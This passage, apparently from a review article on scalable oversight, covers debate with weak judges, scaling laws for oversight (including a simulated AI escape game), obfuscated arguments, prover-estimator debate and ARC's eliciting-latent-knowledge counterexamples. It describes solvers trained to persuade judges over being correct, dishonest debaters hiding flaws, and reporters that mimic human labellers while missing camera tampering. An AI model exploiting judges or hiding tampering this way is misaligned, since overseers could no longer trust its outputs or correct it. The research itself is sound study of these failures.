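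With only five pairs, it is hard to know which feature matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the same research by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. By contrast, when Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, it became easier to exploit but gained more from debate. When the solver could also reply to the critique, its accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and a critique alone. The solver's reply made no difference with the normal judge. A weak judge may therefore gain more from debate, provided it can still follow it.

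The method of training may explain a third disagreement, about whether the critic needs to learn at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored the results. Drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score favours whatever the judge likes, as training does, but leaves the model unchanged. If *N* solutions are ranked from the lowest score (*r* = 1) to the highest (*r* = *N*), the chance of ending up with the one ranked *r* after *n* draws is

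(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

If there are 50 equally likely solutions, the judge's favourite appears in ten draws 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. If that favourite is wrong, letting the judge pick from ten draws makes the mistake nine times as common.

When solutions to programming problems were selected by the judge's score alone, the judge accepted more of them, but fewer were correct. Showing the judge an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain on programming or the two other kinds of task. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic has to be trained along with the solver.

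Selection treats each question separately, so unlike real training, it can't show a solver learning a trick on one problem and using it on the next. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they repeated their experiment with a fifth of the problems, a solver trained on true answers did much better on problems it had seen than on new ones. The gap in reward between seen and new problems was smaller for a solver trained on a judge's verdicts. They infer that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill does. A frozen critic may never learn to expose a trick that works on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit, and its main results rest on just 28 questions, so it treats the value of training the critic as an open question.

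*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that, in debates about texts hidden from the judge, the judge became more accurate after the debaters practised against copies of themselves. But the experiment assigned each debater a side, so it couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answers learns to choose true ones.

### When the gap in ability widens

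All these experiments used a judge only somewhat weaker than the model it judged. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the difference in ability grows. They had models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to enforce it: a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, hiding a flaw in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

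They described the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent, a 24% chance when rated 200 points lower, and a 9% chance when rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on a public chatbot comparison site. A model's rating in a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general ability. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. In the programming game, general ability helped the side hiding the flaw more than the side looking for it.

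A developer could also oversee a very strong model in stages, much as in recursive reward modelling. The gap between overseer and model is smaller at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. With a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, the chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programming game and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The chances fell for stronger final models.

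Even the best of these is little better than a coin toss, which would be unacceptable if a single failure could do serious harm. But the figures extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, which were instructed to play a role and not trained in the games, so they are not forecasts. The debate game also relied on the assumption that the two debaters would not cooperate to deceive the judge. Training could make the overseers better, or it could teach their opponents the kind of exploitation that Kenton and colleagues saw.

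### From AI judges to people

The weaker AI judge in these experiments stands in for a person supervising a more capable model. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, while a person and a far more capable AI would differ in ways that might cause other kinds of failure. People may resist some tricks that fool a language model and fall for others that don't. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments but mostly not those of weaker AI models, so an AI judge's result doesn't set a lower or upper limit on what people would achieve.

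The finding that training tends to expose the weaknesses of a fixed judge probably applies to people too, since the calculation at the start of this section does not depend on the judge being an AI. Wen's study also suggests that what a model learns from an automatic stand-in can work on people, since the model's wrong programs often passed tests that evaluators invented on the spot. It is much less certain that adding a critic would help human judges, because nobody in these studies trained a solver and a critic against them. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because an AI judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems can often check a disputed answer for itself, which a person assessing a research plan may be unable to do.

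Kenton and colleagues expect the current generation of AI to supply the rewards for training the next, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. They do not expect people to judge most outputs directly, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. The human evaluator's job would then be to notice when an AI judge starts to fail. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 75% to 70% while its reward rises. An auditor would need about 600 correctly labelled answers from before the drop and 600 from after for the difference to exceed the usual margin of error. If the auditor finds the model's new mistakes as convincing as the judge does, the auditor will label them correct and miss the drop.

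## Can every true answer be argued for in steps a human can check?

In the debate about the flood wall, Bob wins because he can point to page 171. But he might know that Alice's conclusion is false, perhaps because he has measured the wall himself, without knowing where in her 100,000 words the calculation goes wrong. If the judge can't check his measurement, Bob has no evidence the judge can use.

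In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither debater can find. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all necessary for its conclusion, and exactly one is wrong. How much the judge has to check depends on what the opponent knows.

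| What the opponent knows about the flaw | Chance that one check finds it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which step it is | 100% | 1 |
| That it is among 20 particular steps | 5% | 19 |
| Only that it exists | 0.1% | 950 |

In the top row, the judge reads only about 13 bits under the cross-examination formula in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, and choosing at random what to read reduces this by at most three. However, their debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading is enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

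In the bottom row, random checks barely change what the judge should believe. A judge who starts with a 50% belief that the argument is flawed, checks 100 random steps and finds them all correct should still put the chance of a flaw at 47%. A sound argument would pass the same checks, and a dishonest opponent could object to it in the same words an honest opponent would use against a flawed one, by claiming that there is a flaw somewhere.

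Random checks work much better on a robust argument, meaning one whose conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If it takes at least 100 wrong steps out of 1,000 for the conclusion to fail, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong step when it does. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust debate only for arguments that are robust, or short enough for random checks to find a single flaw. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

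### Building an argument that nobody can fault

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely. She then argues in two steps:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The first step is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one step is wrong. Bob can't tell which without working out whether A is true. Alice can defend each step in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Every round doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one wrong, so ten rounds produce one wrong step among 1,024.

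A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and finding them may take far more computing power than anyone has. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of her statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. When Alice miscounted the primes below one million, Bob could always tell which half had the wrong figure because he could count the primes himself.

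Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because a judge may see that searching for factors is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. They worry more about arguments that look like ordinary reasoning.

### The physics debates

They came across such arguments in debates between people about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but unlikely to be able to solve the debated problems themselves. In each round, the debaters broke a claim into smaller ones and continued with one they disputed.

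The team had already found remedies for several other tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, with no knowledge of the later debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

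None of these remedies solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied, and the only way to find the flaw was to check every claim.

Honest arguments were long and delicate too. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, an honest argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been worked out. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

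This evidence consists of worked examples with no measured failure rate, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Michael and colleagues describe the physics experiments as small-scale tests that used tricky questions to find the limits of debate. Their own debates about hidden stories probably left less room for obfuscation, because a quotation could settle many disputes.

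Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and that split can look just like a good one unless someone works through all of it.

### Writing the whole argument out

A commenter on *Debate update* proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that the honest one could search the other's text for a mistake. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove what such a debate can achieve. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computing power, and the judge needs far less than the debater.

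The basic protocol is again cross-examination, in which Alice writes out a procedure of *T* steps and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Some steps are mechanical, while others require a human judgment, which the theory treats as a black box that returns answers.

The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the procedure is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Bob can redo each written step until he reaches one that doesn't match. Alice could not defend her claim about the large number under these rules, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

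Human judgments vary from person to person, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, which must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might estimate a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the debaters use a random number to decide whether to treat the study as flawed, with a 75% chance that they do, and continue from there. Each supplies part of the random number, so neither can control it.

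Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore requires that if no human answer's probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*ε. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*², and *K* can be as large as the number of steps if every step matters.

Even a constant number of judgments can be large. With the constants printed in the paper and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million ratings. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than practice requires, so far fewer ratings may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

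A more basic limit is that the complete argument must exist in a form that people could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument in this form may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. For example, if the AI's computation took 100,000 steps and the human version took the square of that number, the human version would have ten billion steps.

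### Asking the opponent for odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks claims into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to give reasonable odds rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is.
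2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim and repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human judgment settles the bet.

Until the last round, each bet depends on whether Bob is consistent. Alice gains if his probabilities for the new subclaims imply a different probability for the current claim, in the direction she predicted. She loses if the difference is in the other direction, and Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.

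Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice bets that one of them deserves a higher figure. If the truth then came out, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so her average gain would be

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

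Bob is in the position of a bookmaker, and Alice can profit only if she knows something that his odds leave out.

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ a measure of how delicate the argument is.

- **Completeness:** if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim she raises and has a stable argument, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
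- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with computing needs comparable to hers can hold her average reward to (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. The margin η shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

If Alice answered a third of the questions wrongly, she could therefore earn at most about two-thirds of the reward she would get for answering honestly. Training that rewards her this way should favour correct answers, if it also finds a good enough Bob. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so developers couldn't build him that way.

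### What stability rules out

An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors in its subclaims have a limited effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being changed, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of the total) are wrong, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims, ten 1% risks can add up to 10%, so ρ = 10.

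The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. Picking subclaims at random would take about *q*^*d* debates to find a flaw, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With nine subclaims and four rounds, that is 6,561 debates. If every claim needs all nine of its subclaims, ρ is also 9 and the new protocol is no faster. If a majority is enough and all nine are sound, ρ is only 1.8 and the new protocol needs about ten debates, ignoring constants.

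Having many subclaims also increases the computing power Bob may need. The theorem's bound on it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which grows eightfold with each extra subclaim and reaches about 134 million for nine. A real model might need much less, but the guarantee is weakest for arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence, which are often the stable ones.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice's only argument is delicate, Bob can defeat it by giving slightly too low probabilities to many subclaims, even if her answer is true and both debaters know it. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one, so it rejects both, and some true answers can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of error, but a developer couldn't use those answers.

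### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All these protocols end with a human judgment. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) represents the person as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer. Asking the same question repeatedly averages out noise in the answers but does not correct a systematic mistake.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. For example, if five jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. However, on a type of question that each juror gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent jurors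 is right only 32% of the time, so a dishonest debater would try to steer towards such questions.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that sampling an AI model repeatedly to form a jury adds little when the samples' errors are correlated. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge that preferred long critiques voted eight times on each solution, but all eight votes came from the same model and could share that preference.

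In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's votes did better than individual judgments, but no method they tried for combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly, even with more judges. When panels without diversity discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

Diversity can't remove errors that nearly everyone makes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained judges make mistakes such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure they hear).

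### Letting a machine check every step

In mathematics, a program can check the individual steps of an argument in place of a human judge. The argument must be written as a *formal proof*, in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, a program such as Lean finds it every time, so the reader doesn't need to know where to look or be able to follow the proof.

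This makes formal proof the best case for the kind of help that debate is meant to provide. The human still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The proof would be valid, and checking its steps would not reveal the missing requirement that the output contain the original items.

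The theorem about variable human judgments in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has a Lean proof, but the protocol in that proof differs from the printed one. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters, and it uses different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust if they are unsure. Lean also can't establish that a black box with fixed probabilities describes human judgment well.

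An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator debate paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found the error and corrected the definition, and they are now co-authors. A complete Lean proof should have exposed the error, since Lean would not have accepted a step that didn't follow.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models, many of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician can accept that a formally proved statement is true without following the proof, but has to read the statement and its definitions to see whether they match the manuscript's claim. That is usually much less work than checking the proof. For results without a formal proof, someone still has to examine the argument, and a single error in a long one may be as hard to find as in the physics debates.

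Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Debaters would supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would still leave out informal arguments in which small errors can change the conclusion. If a plan depends on 100 judgments, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. No program can check those judgments, and the conclusion isn't stable enough for prover-estimator debate.

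### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, and learning patterns from data. Debate is suited to the first. An expert may have learned from hundreds of physics problems that one approach tends to become messy and another doesn't. That experience can justify confidence, but a judge without it can't check it in a debate. The expert can construct a longer argument from simpler principles, but that argument may not follow the reasoning that led them to the answer, so their experience may not help them find a mistake in it.

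A different problem is that some judgments rest on many weak cues, none of which is convincing alone. Suppose an art dealer notices 20 independent details in a painting, each 1.3 times as common in forgeries as in genuine works. If forgeries and genuine works are equally likely initially, one detail raises the probability of forgery to only 57%, but all 20 raise it to 99.5%. If each detail were only 1.1 times as common in forgeries, all 20 would raise it to 87%.

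No single detail decides whether the painting is a forgery, so the argument may well be stable. But the debate would end with a human judging whether a certain kind of brushstroke is 1.3 or 1.1 times as common in forgeries. The dealer knows this from having seen thousands of paintings, while a layperson has no basis for an opinion. A small error in the same direction on every detail would also change the conclusion considerably, and the members of a lay jury would probably all make the same error.

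Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. They see two options for AI systems that make decisions like these. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue for each case.

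## Could honest assistants still leave people short of what the model knows?

Debate can fail because nobody finds the flaw in an argument or because the judge gets the last step wrong. Even if researchers solved both problems and every AI assistant honestly described what it had found, people could still lack facts that the model under evaluation uses. The assistants might not have those facts either, or might be unable to explain them in terms people understand. Paul Christiano has written about versions of this problem since 2016, and ARC's 2021 argument that better evaluators may not be enough is based on it.

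### An overseer can be more capable and still know less

Christiano called the 2016 version the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer rewards an agent for its work, but may not know something the agent knows about a particular piece of work, even if the overseer is more capable.

One of his examples is plagiarism in art, which is easier to commit than to detect. An agent asked for an original picture can copy an obscure one. To catch the copying, the overseer may have to compare the result with every picture the agent could have seen. If there are ten million and the overseer only has time to check 100,000 at random, it will find the source 1% of the time, however good a critic it is. If the copies get high ratings, training will encourage copying.

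An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at the picture. According to *Informed oversight*, a short formal treatment from 2016, this would let the overseer use all the agent's information, but only if the overseer understood something about how the agent's mind works. Taylor and colleagues (2016), who listed informed oversight among eight research topics, asked how to train the agent to help the overseer assess it. For example, the agent could list the pictures it had looked at, though the overseer would need some reason to believe the list was complete.

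Training can give a model this kind of advantage without copying. *Gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the numbers that define a network, with each small change meant to slightly reduce its errors. The network may learn a useful pattern that nobody has put into words. An overseer can study the same data, but its explicit reasoning may not find everything that gradient descent found.

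### An overseer that knows at least as much as any model

In 2019 Christiano tried to define the property that an overseer would need, and called it *universality*. An overseer, such as a person with many AI assistants, is universal if its beliefs are at least as good as any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to any computation it has to oversee, such as a trained model.

Christiano defines "at least as good" from the point of view of a third party who is deciding whom to trust. If A is universal from that person's point of view, then on hearing A's and C's estimates of the same quantity, the person would go with A's, and C's would add nothing. If C had a plan to trick A, the person would not expect it to work, although C might still succeed by luck. The definition refers to a third party because even a better-informed A won't be closer to the truth on every question, since true information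 sometimes moves a belief in the wrong direction. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient has a cough may raise their estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 2% to 10%. If the patient only has a cold, the doctor is now further from the truth.

The definition depends on who the third party is. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano described the definition as preliminary and hoped someone would find one without this dependence.

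He was mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. An overseer can use more resources per case than the model if it doesn't have to review every case. If judging an action takes ten times the resources of producing it, and the overseer judges one action in 100, oversight adds 10% to the resources used.

One of Christiano's test cases shows why universality is hard to achieve. In it, C predicts what will happen in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in the room. C contains a lot of information about them, but no part of the computation is labelled "Alice". To know everything contained in C, the overseer has to work out which patterns of atoms are people. The reporter in the SmartVault, the imaginary building whose AI guards a diamond, has to translate in the same way.

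### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues approached the vault problem as a game between two players:

1. The *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The *breaker* describes a case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.

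The builder can then argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new proposal.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail, however unlikely, because they fear that a method that works for AI at about human level could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also point out that researchers can test many proposals on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

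In the breaker's cases, both the predictor and the people reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables joined by probabilities. A person's network might have a variable for whether a thief is in the vault, which affects another for where the diamond is. Real models are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that can't handle this simple case probably won't work on real models either.

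The obvious way to train the reporter is on labels from people who watch the video, but a reporter that simulates those people fits the labels perfectly. In the next three proposals, the builder tries to produce labels that such a reporter would get wrong.

### Ask the person who made the plan

In the first proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels what happened. The operator knows what the plan was meant to do, so their labels can be right where an observer's would be wrong.

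Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If every observer thought of three weaknesses at random, only 3% would check number 9. A reporter that simulates an observer would therefore contradict most of the operator's labels, and training would penalise it.

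The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer. It checks for all 100 weaknesses, finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. It can't be perfectly thorough, since the operator might hide something behind a code that would take impossibly long to crack. But the reporter can use the predictor's computation, so a trick that defeats this reporter also defeats the predictor, and then an honest reporter would be wrong too. So none of the operator's labels favours honesty over thorough simulation.

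The two reporters differ once a more capable AI operates the vault. The AI might use a fact about transistors that no person knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough reporter would find nothing wrong because it reasons only with human concepts, while the direct translator would report the tampering.

### Have honest assistants do the science

If people don't know a relevant fact about transistors, they could learn it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants could speed this up until an operator understood transistors well enough to carry out the memory attack and label it correctly. The thorough reporter from the last round would label the same attack incorrectly.

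Christiano and colleagues mention debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as ways to train the assistants, and acknowledge that none of these may be viable. For the sake of argument, they assume that the methods succeed, so that the assistants do science and honestly describe the results as well as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even under this assumption.

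This is a large assumption. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect errors when AI agents do AI safety research. Training would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble human mistakes. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right. These problems would add to the one ARC describes, which affects even perfectly honest assistants.

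The breaker's counterexample is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. Gradient descent keeps whatever changes improve a network's predictions, while people change their minds in response to arguments and experiments that they can follow. These processes have little in common, so there is no obvious reason why they should produce the same knowledge for the same effort.

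Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that could also explain, step by step, why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost much more to train. If so, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks that predict well, and people might know nothing else about those networks.

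This counts as a counterexample because ARC wants a *competitive* method, meaning one that needs only a little more computation than training the same model without it. Suppose a predictor costs $100 million to train and the developer can spend another $10 million on oversight. If teaching people everything relevant that the predictor has learned would cost $1 billion, that budget will pay for only part of it. The bad reporter simulates people who have learned that part. Its answers match every label those people can give, but they miss any tampering that depends on the rest of what the predictor has learned.

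### Search for the concepts people should adopt

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people might use it to improve their own concepts. *Imitative generalisation* searches for the set of ideas that would let people make the best predictions if they adopted it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the proposal using photographs of dogs.

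In her example, workers have to name the breed of each dog but don't know the breeds. They have one set of labelled photos, in which every husky is on snow, and one unlabelled set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that a photo with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photos, though a person would find the second one absurd.

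Imitative generalisation makes use of that reaction. The search is for a set of instructions, *z*, that maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(label | photo, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The second adds up how strongly people following the instructions would expect the correct label for each labelled photo. Asking people about every possible set of instructions would take far too long, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photos, and a final model learns from those labels. Models only imitate people on the kinds of cases they trained on, and the step from snow to grass depends on human judgment.

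Suppose there are 100 labelled photos of huskies, and people using either rule would be 90% confident of the right label on each. The natural logs of those probabilities sum to −10.5 for each rule. If people give the wolf rule a prior probability of one in ten and the snow rule one in 10,000, adding the logs of the priors brings the totals to −12.8 for the wolf rule and −19.7 for the snow rule, so the wolf rule scores higher.

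Instructions for a real task would be far longer. Barnes calls the idea more a research proposal than an algorithm and considers the form of *z* its main difficulty. Writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, and it is unclear how any text could teach a person to predict protein folding.

Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dog ears. Even a blind person could then label a photo by checking which neurons were active. But the notes might be false. If a neuron detects snow, a note calling it a husky detector could fit the labelled photos as well as a true note would. People could reject that note if they saw that nothing about ears, tails or fur affected the neuron, but it isn't clear that they could check a large network this way.

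### When the best concepts leave out the diamond

Christiano and colleagues again assume that the technical difficulties are solved. In the vault example, they want the search to add what people don't know about transistors without changing familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". The breaker's counterexample is an *ontology mismatch*, in which the concepts that predict best don't match human ones. The best set of concepts might not include diamonds. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but couldn't say whether the diamond was still in the vault, which is the label the reporter needs. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

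In the dog example, if the snow rule made people 97% confident of each correct label instead of 90%, its total would be −12.3 and it would beat the wolf rule, even though people consider the snow rule a thousand times less likely. The more data there is, the smaller the predictive advantage an alien set of concepts needs to win.

Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch. An AI might represent the world as atoms where people see solid objects, or it might predict events from principles about societies that never mention what individuals believe or want. They consider the atoms example a useful illustration but not very likely. They worry most about messy cases, in which the model's representations contain little that a person would recognise as a concept.

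In online discussion of the 2021 report, its authors explained that they always assume a correct translation exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily, much as a quantum physicist can still talk about tables and chairs. They worry that training might not reward the AI for giving that translation, not that the AI has no idea what a diamond is.

People might also be able to find the translation themselves once they had the model's concepts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but only a few years to find ourselves in it, because the right match might be obvious once someone saw it. They don't rely on this, since nobody has described how people would recognise the right match in an arbitrary model, and a developer might not have a few years.

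### Other ways to get better labels

Readers of the 2021 report proposed many alternatives. One was to train the vault's AI in a simulation, where the developers can look up whether the diamond is there. The reply was that it is already hard to get simple robots to behave in the real world as they did in a simulation, and that a more capable AI would notice more differences between the two.

Another reader suggested a series of evaluators of increasing strength. The first, H₁, would be easy to fool. Whenever the reporter deceived an evaluator, the developers would impose a severe penalty and move on to a slightly stronger evaluator, up to an ordinary person at H₁₀₀. After being caught ten times, the reporter might learn never to deceive anyone. One of the report's authors replied that it might instead learn to predict where the series would end and start answering as H₁₀₀ would. No label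 could then expose it, because the developers have no evaluator stronger than H₁₀₀. The author agreed that the reporter might become honest in practice but was somewhat sceptical.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published counterexamples to several proposals from other researchers. It generally thought that giving the human evaluator more time, an AI assistant or any other advantage was unlikely to solve the problem, and that a solution would probably have to use the way the reporter computes its answers. One author added that methods that help the evaluator could still surprise ARC, but that it would hold them to a higher standard.

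### How much of the argument depends on cost?

The counterexamples rest on different assumptions, and only some of them involve a limited budget.

| Who supplies the labels | Bad reporter that still fits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the plan | Reasons as well as possible with existing human concepts | The model uses a fact outside those concepts |
| People whom honest assistants have taught | Reasons as well as possible with what the assistants could teach | Teaching people the rest costs too much |
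| People using the best concepts that a search can find | Reasons as those people would | The best concepts leave out familiar ones, and matching the two takes too long |

The assumption in the second row is an empirical claim that Christiano and colleagues have not tested. They consider it plausible, but say that it would be defeated by a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

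The AlphaFold comparison is only weak support. Explaining why a protein folds is a much bigger task than answering a question about it. A chemist who wants to know whether a drug will fit a protein needs its correct shape but not the explanation. Human intuition about protein folding is also poor, so the gap may be smaller in subjects that suit people better. Barnes reports that researchers at OpenAI learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying pictures of what the neurons in image networks respond to, though she doesn't estimate how much effort this took.

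An experiment could measure the gap in a subject with an answer key. Researchers would record the cost of training a predictor and the cost of getting people and their assistants to answer plain questions as well as an honest report from the predictor would. They would have to repeat this with predictors of several sizes. The table shows two invented patterns that look the same in the smallest experiment.

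| Cost of training the predictor | Cost of bringing people level, if proportional | Cost of bringing people level, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $1 billion |

In the first pattern, oversight always adds 10% to the resources needed, and the counterexample fails for that subject. In the second, oversight needs ten times the resources of the largest predictor. Like sandwiching, the experiment would work only for facts that someone can check.

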